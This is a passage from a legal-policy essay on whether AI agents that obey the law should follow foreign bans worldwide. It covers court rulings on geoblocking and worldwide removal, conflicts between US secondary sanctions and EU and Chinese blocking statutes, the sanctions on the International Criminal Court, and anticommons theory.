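A state can control the advertisements people see inside its borders without also controlling a Canadian website only if companies and agents can obey its law in one place and ignore it in another. Premise 4 of the critic's argument is that an agent cannot, or may not, limit its obedience this way. Websites routinely limit their obedience this way by geoblocking, and courts have argued for more than ten years about whether that is enough.

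Whether a state's law applies to what a company does is a separate question from how far the company has to go to comply, though these arguments often merge the two. A European law can bind an American search engine and still require it to change only what people in Europe see. So even if the distant state's law did apply to an agent's developer, the agent wouldn't necessarily have to refuse the Canadian user.

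The leading rulings are the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU's *Google v CNIL* and *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (both 2019), the Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019) and the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024).

| Case | Material in dispute | How far removal had to reach |
|---|---|---|
| *Equustek* | Websites selling a device allegedly based on stolen trade secrets | Google's search results worldwide |
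| *CNIL* | Links that appear when someone searches for a person's name | The whole EU, but not beyond it |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | A Facebook post calling an Austrian politician a traitor | EU law allows national courts to order worldwide removal |
| *Swami Ramdev* | Videos based on a book about a yoga teacher and businessman | Worldwide if someone uploaded them from India, otherwise only India |
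| *eSafety* | A video of a stabbing in a Sydney church | Australia only, in a preliminary ruling |

### Courts that stopped at the border

Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from the European versions and later offered to block them for anyone searching from the requester's country. The CNIL fined it €100,000.

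The Court of Justice of the EU agreed with the CNIL that EU law applied. Google's French subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for the search engine, and the court treated the engine's many national versions as a single operation. But it held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Many countries don't recognize this right or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information, and nothing in the law's wording showed that EU legislators had chosen to apply the right beyond the EU. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal under their own standards, but in 2020 France's highest administrative court canceled the CNIL's fine because no French law gave the CNIL that power.

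In the Australian case, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take down 65 posts containing a video of a man stabbing a bishop. X agreed to block them in Australia, but the commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their traffic appear to come from another country. Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that the law protected everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users, and that only worldwide removal would keep the posts from all of them. But the law required only "all reasonable steps", and he held that these did not include letting an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see on X. The commissioner later dropped the case, according to a report linked in The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court*.

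Both courts relied on the legislature not having said that its law applied worldwide. The European judges thought that the EU could require worldwide removal if it chose to, and Kennett said that the Australian parliament would have needed to state that intention clearly. He quoted an earlier Australian judge's remark that most statutes, read literally, "would apply to the whole world", although courts presume that they don't. An agent that followed this presumption would avoid many refusals caused by carelessly drafted foreign laws.

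The presumption doesn't help with the cartoon, though, because the distant state's ban expressly covers the whole world. The state's courts would have no ambiguity about the ban's reach to resolve, so someone else, such as the agent's developer or the Canadian government, would have to set the territorial limit.

### Courts that went further

In *Equustek*, a distributor called Datalink allegedly used the trade secrets of Equustek, a small Canadian manufacturer, to make a competing device. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling the device through a changing set of websites. Google blocked more than 300 of them from its Canadian search page but left them in its results elsewhere. In 2014 a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove the sites worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by 7 votes to 2, as Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal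 Order Upheld Against Google* reports.

The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would have done little to help Equustek, because most of Datalink's sales were outside the country. Since Google did business in British Columbia, the courts there had power over the company and could use it to control what Google did anywhere. Justice Abella, quoted by Fortune (2017), saw no serious free-speech issue in the case because she thought freedom of expression doesn't require "the facilitation of the unlawful sale of goods". The two dissenting judges thought that Google was not helping Datalink do wrong and that Equustek had other remedies it hadn't tried, according to McMillan's *The New Frontier of Jurisdiction*.

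The Supreme Court allowed Google to ask the courts in British Columbia to change the order if obeying it would force Google to break another country's law. The court did not require Equustek to show that the order was legal in each country, which the law professor Michael Geist calls a key aspect of the decision (Geist 2017).

Google then sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). The court relied on Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek didn't defend the case, and the judge didn't decide whether the order violated the First Amendment. When Google took this decision back to Canada, the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to change the order in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v.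 Jack* (2018). American law gave Google the right to list Datalink's websites but didn't require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

That reasoning is dangerous when applied to speech. Hardly any country requires its people to publish satire, so the Canadian user would break no Canadian law by leaving the cartoon unpublished. On a strict reading, the exception would almost never protect a speaker from a foreign ban. British Columbia's appeals court had suggested a better test in 2015, which was that courts should not make an order that has a realistic chance of offending another state's core values. A worldwide ban on religious satire would fail that test in Canada. Google was able to argue its case before several judges, but the Canadian user would get no hearing if an agent obeyed the foreign ban.

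The other two rulings allow worldwide removal for different reasons. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the EU's court held only that the EU's e-commerce rules don't prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, provided that the national court respects international law. In *Swami Ramdev*, the Delhi court reasoned that someone who uploads a video from India makes it available around the world, so a company must remove it worldwide. The court required companies only to block access from India to videos uploaded elsewhere.

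The Delhi rule would give the distant state no power over the Canadian cartoon, because the user uploads it in Canada. But the rule is hard on critics inside the state that makes the law, since an Indian who criticizes a powerful businessman could lose his foreign readers as well as his Indian ones.

### Why victims ask for worldwide removal

The best argument for worldwide orders concerns intimate images published without consent. In March 2025 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles complaints about such images, ordered X and other companies to remove one of a woman. X blocked it only for users in Canada. In September the tribunal decided that this did not comply with its order and fined X C$100,000, the maximum. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's X faces Canadian fine for not removing non-consensual intimate images* (2025) reports the tribunal's finding that most people in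 the world could still view the image on X, and that the woman had to live with knowing this.

X argued that a Canadian province could not constitutionally order removal worldwide, and the tribunal said it had no authority to consider constitutional questions. X then took the case to the province's Supreme Court, where it argued that geoblocking was enough, according to iNFOnews.

Blocking the image only in Canada still leaves the woman injured, because her relatives abroad can see it, a future employer in Seattle can find it, and anyone with a VPN can copy it and post it again in Canada. The European judges similarly accepted in *CNIL* that what people outside the EU see about someone can immediately harm that person inside it. Canadians therefore have an interest in what foreigners look at, contrary to the suggestion that they have none.

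However, the case for worldwide removal is strongest where countries already agree. Many countries prohibit publishing intimate images without consent. The United States made it a federal crime in 2025, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An agent that followed only its user's law would therefore usually refuse to post such an image. Some companies also remove material everywhere after a regulator's request or notice, as Meta and Reddit did with the stabbing video, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. Victims need a foreign law to apply worldwide only when the user's own law allows the image and the company won't remove it everywhere.

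A rule could fill that gap by making worldwide orders available to an identifiable person who has suffered a serious personal injury, but not to a state that objects to an idea. This would distinguish the intimate image from the cartoon. The rule would need a narrow list of injuries, because rulers also claim personal injuries. The claimants in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* and *Swami Ramdev* were public figures complaining of insults, and Thailand's king is an identifiable person too. Countries would probably agree on intimate images much sooner than on defamation.

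### Twitter's compromise

Before 2012, Twitter could only remove a tweet worldwide. In January of that year, it announced that it could withhold a tweet in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. It would show local users a notice in place of the tweet and send the legal demands it received to Chilling Effects, a public database now called Lumen. It first used the system in October, to hide the account of a banned neo-Nazi group from users in Germany.

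Country-by-country withholding became the standard compromise among large platforms. The company obeys each government's law within that government's country and keeps its users there. Critics said that Twitter was helping censors, but removing a tweet for everyone, or refusing and having the whole service blocked, was often worse.

A law-deferring agent could apply each law only where it was made and still lack two safeguards of Twitter's system. Twitter waited for a legal demand about particular content, whereas an agent would refuse before the content was published or anyone had complained. Twitter also told people what it had withheld. Unless a developer requires its agent to name the law behind a refusal, a user may think that the agent can't do the task or that the company objects on moral grounds.

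### One purchase in four countries

A chatbot can use instructions or filters specific to the user's country to vary its answers, much as Twitter varied its pages. This works well because an answer normally has one reader in one place, but an agent's action can involve people in several places.

Suppose a user in Canada is writing an article about loneliness in cities and asks an agent to buy a photograph and publish it with the article. The agent runs on servers in the United States. It buys a street scene from a photographer in Brazil, and the picture shows a woman who lives in France. French law generally lets people refuse publication of photographs of themselves, with exceptions for news and art, while American law more readily allows pictures that illustrate articles on matters of public interest.

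| Rule for choosing the law | Law it selects | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Canada | The woman loses the protection of French law |
| Where the servers are | United States | The company could change the law by moving its machines |
| Where the seller is | Brazil | The seller's location has little to do with the woman's privacy |
| Where the affected person is | France | The agent has to find out who she is and where she lives |
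| Everywhere involved | All four | The strictest law prevails, so the agent may have to refuse |

Saying that a law applies in "Canada" can be too vague, because some laws differ by province. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld damages for a teenager after an arts magazine published a photograph of her sitting on a Montreal doorstep. She won under Quebec law and might well have lost in another province.

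The server rule is the easiest to apply but the hardest to justify, because a company may move its servers to get cheaper electricity, and that shouldn't change the rights of the woman in France. The EU has already moved away from a similar rule. According to the legal texts set out in *Google v CNIL*, its 1995 data-protection directive covered foreign companies that used equipment in the EU. The GDPR instead covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there.

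A lawyer would probably apply different laws to different parts of the transaction. The photographer's contract may name the law that governs the sale, the user's and the seller's countries may both tax it, and the woman's privacy complaint is a separate matter. Kolt and colleagues recognize that the relevant jurisdiction can depend on the kind of action as well as on where people are. Under this approach, the agent has to divide the task into parts and choose a law for each.

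The agent also has to know which of its actions it can limit by territory. It could publish the photograph everywhere except France, but it can't exclude Brazil from its payment to the photographer. Payments, job offers, deleted files and running code have no audience to divide by country, so they resemble the merger in Bradford's account of non-divisibility. If Brazil prohibited the sale, the agent couldn't use geoblocking to obey the prohibition in Brazil and ignore it elsewhere, so it would have to choose between obeying and ignoring it.

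The technical half of premise 4 is therefore wrong about publishing and partly right about other actions. But even an indivisible action gives a state power only over transactions that involve that state. If the distant state banned buying photographs of women, an agent could refuse to buy them from photographers there and keep buying them in Brazil.

### Wrong locations, VPNs and downloaded models

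Companies usually infer a user's location from an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The inferred location can be wrong when an employer sends all its staff's traffic through headquarters, or when someone uses a foreign phone plan while traveling. If a company handled 100 million requests a day and placed 99.5 percent of them in the right country, it would still misplace 500,000 a day. In most cases the two countries' laws would allow the same thing, but some Canadians would be refused cartoons because they appeared to be in another country.

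Someone in the distant state can use a VPN to appear to be in Canada and get the unrestricted agent. Courts have not required location-based blocking to be perfect. In *CNIL* the court required measures that at least "seriously discourage" Europeans from reaching the links, and in the Australian case Kennett refused to order worldwide removal even though he knew that VPN users could still watch the video. A developer that makes a reasonable effort to find its users' locations has a good argument in courts like these that it has done enough, but the distant state's courts may demand more.

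Agents also interfere with other companies' geoblocking. When an agent opens a web page, the site usually receives the IP address of a data center, not the user's. A user in the UK might therefore use an agent on American servers to read a forum that blocks UK visitors. The agent could tell each site which country its user is in, but that would reveal personal information, and the site would have to trust the agent's answer.

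The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't geoblock because it doesn't see the requests and can't tell a copy in Vancouver from one in the distant state. If it trains the model to obey the distant state's ban, the model will also refuse in Vancouver, and if it doesn't, people in the distant state can get the unrestricted model. The sensible course is to leave such bans out of the weights and let whoever runs a copy add the local rules. A company that offers an agent to the public could do this with a filter. This would not satisfy a government that wanted to control what people run on their own laptops, but that government would have to enforce its law against people on its own territory, as states have long done.

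### People inside the censoring state

With a territorial limit, the distant state can no longer veto the cartoon. The agent publishes it for the Canadian, and readers in Brazil and Kenya can see it. Whether readers in the distant state can see it depends on which version of the limit the developer chooses. If only the user's location matters, those readers can open the page until their government blocks it. If readers' locations matter too, the agent has to set up geoblocking on the user's website, which many small sites can't easily do. The second version makes the Canadian do some of the distant state's censorship, so a developer would need a good reason to choose it.

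People in the distant state who use an agent themselves gain very little from either version. The agent refuses to draw the cartoon for them and may refuse to summarize a foreign article about it. They could be worse off than before agents existed, since a human printer or translator might ignore a ban that police rarely enforce, and a law-deferring agent would not. Under Pakistani law, the agent would refuse to help an Ahmadi in Lahore write a web page that called him a Muslim, even though an Ahmadi in Toronto could publish the same page.

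## Contradictory commands: secondary sanctions and blocking statutes

Limiting each law to its own territory works badly when two states both have a real connection to the same act and give opposite orders about it. For example, US law can require a German company with an American owner to refuse Iranian customers, while EU law forbids the company to refuse them in order to comply with the US law. The agent asked for an essay on the Armenian genocide could satisfy both Cyprus and Turkey by publishing nothing, but the German company can break EU law by doing nothing.

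### How sanctions reach foreigners

Primary sanctions bind people and transactions within a state's jurisdiction. For example, American companies may not deal with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, a blacklist that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealing with a target even if the deal has no link to American territory.

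The usual penalty is loss of access, the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described. A foreign bank that handles a blacklisted company's money may lose its accounts at American banks, and it can't easily move dollars without them. A manufacturer may end up on the blacklist itself, after which American companies can't sell it chips, software or cloud storage.

Primary sanctions can also reach foreigners. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to processing billions of dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012. It forfeited more than $8.8 billion and paid a $140 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The payments were in dollars and went through the American financial system. infonews.ca's *French bank BNP Paribas pleads guilty, will pay nearly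 $9 billion* reports that they passed through the bank's own New York office. The US relied on this territorial link, although people often cite the case to show the power of secondary sanctions. If BNP had made the payments in euros through Paris alone, the US could have threatened to cut the bank off but would have had a much weaker basis for prosecuting it.

The US still uses both kinds heavily. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), it sanctioned 22 entities in November 2026 over alleged links to Iran's "shadow banking" network, 16 of them in Dubai and only four in Iran. An agent may pay a Dubai trading company without detecting its link to Iran.

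The EU objects to secondary sanctions but has moved closer to them. Its July 2026 package against Russia extended transaction bans to more banks in third countries (Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, *21st EU Sanctions Package*, 2026). These bans are formally primary sanctions because they bind European companies, but a foreign bank that loses its European business faces pressure similar to that of secondary sanctions.

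### The EU's ban on compliance

A blocking statute forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to comply with specified foreign laws. The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, which restricted even Europeans' trade with those countries, according to *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*. An annex lists the American laws the regulation covers. The EU updated the list in August 2018, after President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

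The regulation has three main parts:

- Ban on compliance: Under *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96, Article 5* (1996), people and companies in the EU may not comply with a listed law, whether directly or through a subsidiary, and whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act.
- Damages: *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96, Article 6* (1996) lets anyone harmed by the application of a listed law recover their losses and legal costs from whoever caused them.
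- Authorization: A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing to would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. The Commission submits a draft decision to a committee of member states.

The right to damages is limited because the US government, which causes most of the harm, is immune from most lawsuits in European courts. A victim's most realistic defendant is therefore another company that obeyed the American law.

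### Bank Melli and Deutsche Telekom

Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, had a branch in Hamburg that bought its phone and internet service from Telekom Deutschland. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States. In November 2018 the US put Bank Melli back on the SDN list. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* describes how Telekom Deutschland canceled all the bank's contracts within two weeks, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for authorization.

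A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep Bank Melli connected until the normal notice period ended, but thought that an ordinary termination with notice would be lawful. The bank appealed, and the appeals court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. Polieri and Nazar write that Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the EU court, considered a termination invalid unless the company could justify it by something other than American sanctions.

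The court ruled in December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even when no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company can still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying American law, the company has to prove in court that it wasn't, according to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination, unless this would harm the company disproportionately, given the regulation's aims. In judging proportionality, the court should also consider whether the company had asked for authorization, which Telekom hadn't.

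The court was therefore somewhat more lenient toward companies than Hogan, but it still made their motives decisive. Those motives are hard to judge here because the fear of losing American customers is an ordinary commercial concern and also the means by which secondary sanctions work.

Many companies have followed American law anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, the same month that the EU updated its list. EU exports to Iran fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019, though some of that decline had other causes, such as Iran's recession. Companies have a clear incentive to follow American law. The maximum German fine for breaking the ban on compliance is €500,000, and BNP's American penalties were more than 10,000 times larger.

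### A payment under two laws

Suppose a German payment company with an American owner uses an AI agent to make payments. An Iranian carpet exporter with an account there tells the agent to send €8,000 to a dye supplier in Italy. The EU restored many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, but this example assumes they allow the payment, since otherwise EU and US law would both forbid it.

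US regulations forbid American-owned foreign companies to do business with Iran and punish the parent company if they do. Those regulations are on the EU blocking statute's list, so the German company is forbidden to obey them. EU payment rules also require the money to arrive by the end of the next business day.

| What the agent does | Under US law | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of the US sanctions | Lawful | Breaks the ban on compliance, so the company risks a fine and a lawsuit from the exporter |
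| Pays | Breaks the sanctions, so the American parent risks a penalty | Lawful |
| Stops and asks its principal | Lawful while the money stays where it is | May miss the payment deadline, and a long delay because of the sanctions is itself a way of complying with them |

If both laws apply, a rule to obey every applicable law excludes all three choices. The rule gives no basis for choosing which law to break, because it doesn't rank them. Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021) describes European companies with sanctioned Iranian partners as also having to choose which law to break.

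There is one lawful option left. Let U be what US law permits and E what EU law permits:

U = {refuse because of US law, refuse for another reason, wait}

E = {pay, refuse for another reason}

The agent can comply with both laws only by refusing for a reason other than the sanctions, such as the exporter's failure to supply documents that the company requires from every customer. The agent may not have such a reason.

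The conflict is also weaker if the company has no American owner and the payment stays in euros between European banks. The US may then punish the company by cutting it off from American business, but it arguably hasn't forbidden the payment. An agent that cares about legality but not punishment would pay, while the AI henchman would refuse to protect its principal's American business. This reverses the cartoon case, where the henchman published and the law-deferring agent refused.

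Not everyone accepts this distinction between a threat and a prohibition. Elvinger Hoss describes a 2012 American statute on Iran as prohibiting "any person" from trading with blacklisted entities outside the US. An agent that accepted that description would again face contradictory commands.

### Why companies have more exits than agents

Companies that cut off sanctioned customers often give a reason other than American sanctions. When SWIFT, the payment-messaging company, suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018, it cited the stability of the global financial system and didn't mention the sanctions. Under the *Bank Melli* ruling, a company may have to prove such an explanation, but there is rarely a written record that employees were obeying American law if lawyers told them not to create one.

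An honest agent can't invent a reason for refusing a payment, and a record of its reasoning may show that it looked up the sanctions and refused because of them. It could decline to explain itself without lying, but EU payment rules generally require a payment company to tell a customer why it refused an order, and a court can also ask for the reason.

A genuine general policy would be safer. According to Vinge's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions*, Hogan thought that a company could rely on a social-responsibility policy that it applied consistently. An agent might apply such a policy to customers more consistently than people would. The company would still need a real purpose for the policy, and a policy that in practice excluded only Iranians would convince few judges.

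Another way out is to get permission, either from the Commission to obey American law or from OFAC to make the payment. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* reports that the Hamburg court thought the Commission granted authorizations rather restrictively, and that the mere risk of economic loss was not enough to get one. According to Borovikov, Engelen and colleagues' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), the EU's General Court made this option a little broader in December 2025, when it accepted that an authorization can, exceptionally, apply retroactively. The sanctioned customer has no say in the procedure.

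Retroactive permission mainly helps a company that complies first and gets approval later. A strictly law-deferring agent can't break a law hoping the Commission will excuse it afterwards. The agent can fill in both applications quickly, but neither authority is likely to answer by the next business day.

Finally, a company can accept the fine. A German company may find €500,000 a reasonable price for keeping its American business. But an agent that accepted fines as a cost of doing business would be the "bad man" that law-following agents are supposed to replace. O'Keefe and colleagues would tolerate some legal risks, but this case is different because the agent knows that it would break one law or the other.

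So the agent will probably have to hand the decision to a person. That is sensible for one carpet exporter, but a payment company with thousands of such payments would need a standing rule, and somebody would have to decide which law takes priority. The person may also tell the agent to reject the payment and blame missing documents. If the documents aren't missing, an honest agent has to refuse that instruction too.

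European regulators might welcome AI agents that record their real reasons for acting. One of the blocking statute's main weaknesses is that companies can hide their motives, and such records would make the statute much easier to enforce.

### China's blocking orders

China created similar tools in 2021. Under its blocking rules, a government working group assesses whether a foreign measure improperly interferes with Chinese companies' trade with other countries. If the group finds that it does, the Commerce Ministry can order people in China not to comply with the measure. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, forbids organizations and individuals from implementing other countries' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets victims sue those who do.

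In March 2025, the Chinese government issued detailed provisions for carrying out the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That October, it barred people in China from dealing with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, because the subsidiaries had assisted a US investigation into Chinese shipping. In effect, China punished companies for cooperating with the government of the country where they operated. It suspended the measure in November.

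The ministry issued its first order under the blocking rules on 2 May 2026 (Yilmaz, 2026, *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*). The order prohibited compliance with American sanctions on five refineries, including a large one owned by Hengli, which the US accused of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. A month earlier, OFAC had warned banks around the world about the risks of dealing with independent Chinese refineries, according to NDTV's *China Invokes First-ever "Blocking Order" Against US Sanctions*. A Shanghai bank with dollar accounts therefore has the same problem as the German payment company. On 24 June, China's Supreme Court held that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is mandatory, according to Vinge's *Sanctions update 3 2026* (2026). This usually means that companies can't avoid a law by choosing foreign law for their contracts.

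*China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order*, in the state newspaper Global Times, justifies the order by pointing to the EU's 1996 regulation. The methods are comparable, but the Chinese order names five companies, whereas the EU lists foreign statutes. An agent could check a payment against five names fairly easily, but to apply the EU's list it must also work out why its principal wants to refuse the payment.

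### The International Criminal Court's software

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions over its investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the US blacklisted its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from Germany.

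On 9 October 2026 the US blacklisted the International Criminal Court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes the licenses the US issued to let some dealings continue. One covers telecommunications, cybersecurity, cloud storage and business software, and has no expiry date. A broader one covers salaries, rent and routine services but ends on 7 April 2027, and the US may adjust it depending on whether the court's member countries address American concerns. None of the licenses covers the judges and prosecutors whom the US has sanctioned individually. An American company may therefore store the court's files but generally can't provide services to a sanctioned judge unless another license allows it.

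Some European companies have gone further than American law requires. Banks, insurers and digital service providers have been blocking payments and services out of caution, according to a European Parliament report described in The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026). These companies risk American penalties if they involve an American bank, and may be blacklisted if they give the ICC substantial support. But refusing service doesn't violate the EU's blocking statute, because the EU hasn't added the ICC sanctions to the list of foreign laws the statute covers.

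In November, the Parliament voted 438 to 168 for a report urging the EU to update and activate the blocking statute. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) wants the Commission to act before the temporary license expires. According to Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, the Commission could add the sanctions to the statute's list without a positive vote from the member states or the Parliament. The article argues that the statute could work better for the ICC than it did for Iran, because a caterer in The Hague has less to lose in the US than a large bank does. That is probably right about caterers, but the court also depends on banks and software companies. Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reported that the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still wouldn't say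 on 4 December whether the EU would use the statute.

A law-deferring agent might serve the court better than a nervous banker. If it worked for a Dutch bank and the payment had no American link, it could conclude that no law forbade it to pay a sanctioned judge's rent. But if an American company supplied the agent, that company would have to obey the sanctions, and could well be providing a forbidden service by letting the agent help the judge. US sanctions would then extend to the Dutch payment because the software came from an American company, much as they extended to BNP's payments because those were in dollars.

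### The FTC's warning about foreign rules

The US has also warned its own companies against obeying foreign law too broadly. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their encryption to satisfy foreign governments. The FTC named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act.

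Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises secure messages and secretly weakens its encryption for a foreign government deceives its customers. Under his other, more ambitious theory, a company could violate Section 5 merely by applying a policy designed to comply with European law to American users, as *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains.

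Ferguson came close to describing strategic legislation when he suggested that foreign governments might count on companies' incentive to simplify their operations (quoted in TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands*, 2025). On this account, a government could deliberately use the Brussels effect to regulate Americans. The FTC's examples are debatable, though, since Ofcom doesn't claim worldwide effect for the Online Safety Act.

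If Ferguson is right, an American developer could be breaking US law if its agent refused to help an American with a cartoon because of another country's ban. The risk would be greatest if the developer had advertised an agent that does whatever American law allows. If it had clearly disclosed the restriction, the FTC would have to argue that the practice was unfair, which usually requires an injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. Users who can switch to another agent can avoid the injury fairly easily. The letters are also only warnings, and a court may not accept the broader theory.

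### Canceling another state's leverage

A blocking statute is itself a strategic law. The EU wants European companies to trade with Iran on Europe's terms, but it can't repeal American sanctions. Instead it makes obeying them illegal, so that a company has something to lose either way and the US has to decide whether to punish its allies' companies for following their own law.

The threat of contradictory commands can be enough to make a state hold back its own law. In 1998 the US and the EU reached an understanding over Cuba, and until 2019 successive presidents suspended the part of the American law that Europeans most disliked. The EU had also filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, so the blocking statute wasn't the only pressure.

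Canada also has a blocking statute, which it used to forbid compliance with the American embargo on Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pajamas off its shelves because of the embargo, then put them back after an outcry in Canada. Walmart had valuable stores in Canada, so it had reason to care what Canadians thought.

A state wouldn't need valuable stores or large fines to influence a law-deferring agent. The EU's blocking statute has trouble competing with American penalties because companies compare the cost of breaking each law, but an agent that ignores punishment would give both laws the same weight. Canada could respond to the distant state's ban by forbidding companies to refuse lawful speech because of a foreign law. The agent would then break Canadian law if it refused to publish the cartoon and the distant state's law if it published it. This would cancel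 the distant state's power over the agent only if the agent had some reason to prefer Canadian law. Otherwise, the agent might just stop and ask the user for instructions.

### Foreign compulsion in American courts

American courts have long had to decide how to treat people who say foreign law prevents them from obeying a court order. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property that the US had seized during the Second World War. A judge ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities prohibited their release. The judge dismissed the company's case for disobeying the order.

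The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the company had tried in good faith to get the records and had failed through no fault of its own. But it thought the order had been proper despite the foreign compulsion, and it left the trial court free to draw conclusions against the company from the missing records.

In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two French manufacturers and asked them for documents. The companies replied that a French blocking statute made it a crime to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit except through official channels. The Supreme Court held that an American court could order them to produce the documents anyway. Judges should consider, among other things, how important the evidence is, whether the plaintiffs can get it another way, and how strong each country's interest is. A blocking statute matters only as far as its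 terms and enforcement show a real interest in protecting specific information, so a state gains little by passing one mainly to obstruct American courts.

Both cases were about evidence, not sanctions, but the same reasoning would probably give the German payment company little protection in an American court. The EU's regulation doesn't require anyone to do business with Iran, so the company would struggle to show that European law had forced it to pay. A German court would instead ask whether the company had unlawfully obeyed American sanctions.

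These courts do agree that it matters whether a company tried to resolve the conflict lawfully. *Rogers* favored a company that had made a real effort to obey both countries, and under *Bank Melli* it is relevant whether a company asked for authorization. An agent that stops, applies to both authorities for permission and records its attempts may miss the payment deadline, but its principal will have a better defense in either country than if the agent had quietly picked one law to break.

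## What happens when many states each hold a veto

The German payment company faced opposite orders from two states. Bans alone don't conflict like that, but they accumulate, as the world's speech bans would. An agent becomes more likely to refuse with each additional state whose bans it obeys. Property lawyers and economists have studied a similar arrangement, called an anticommons.

In an anticommons, people underuse a resource because many owners can each exclude others from it. It is the opposite of a commons, such as an open fishing ground, which nobody may close off and people tend to overuse. With law-deferring agents, the resource would be everything the agents could usefully do, and each state whose laws they obeyed worldwide would have a right to exclude others from it.

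### Empty shops and gene patents

Heller (1998) developed the theory to explain why many storefronts in Moscow stood empty in the 1990s while the kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Soviet law had divided authority over buildings among many agencies, and some of them kept their powers after the Soviet Union collapsed. Heller identified thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies that helped decide how people could use commercial property. Several of them could each stop a shop from opening, so traders sold from the sidewalk.

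This famous example may be wrong. Sawers, in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, points out that street trade also dominates retail in most poor countries, where few cities have this tangle of property rights. Russian traders had trouble borrowing money, and a small business could more easily avoid taxes, corrupt officials and gangsters. Nobody had reliable figures on how many shops were empty.

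In 1998 Heller and another law professor, Rebecca Eisenberg, applied the idea to biomedical research. They feared that a company developing a drug or a diagnostic test would need licenses from the owners of many separate patents on genes and laboratory tools, and might give up. Researchers have since looked for this effect, with mixed results:

- Gene patents: Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, used successful and unsuccessful patent applications to study what happened to research on the genes they claimed. On average, patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.
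- Patents in general: The US appeals court for patent cases assigns its judges at random, which Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used to isolate the effect of losing a patent. When the court invalidated one, later citations to it rose by 50 percent on average. Patents held back later work in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs or chemicals.
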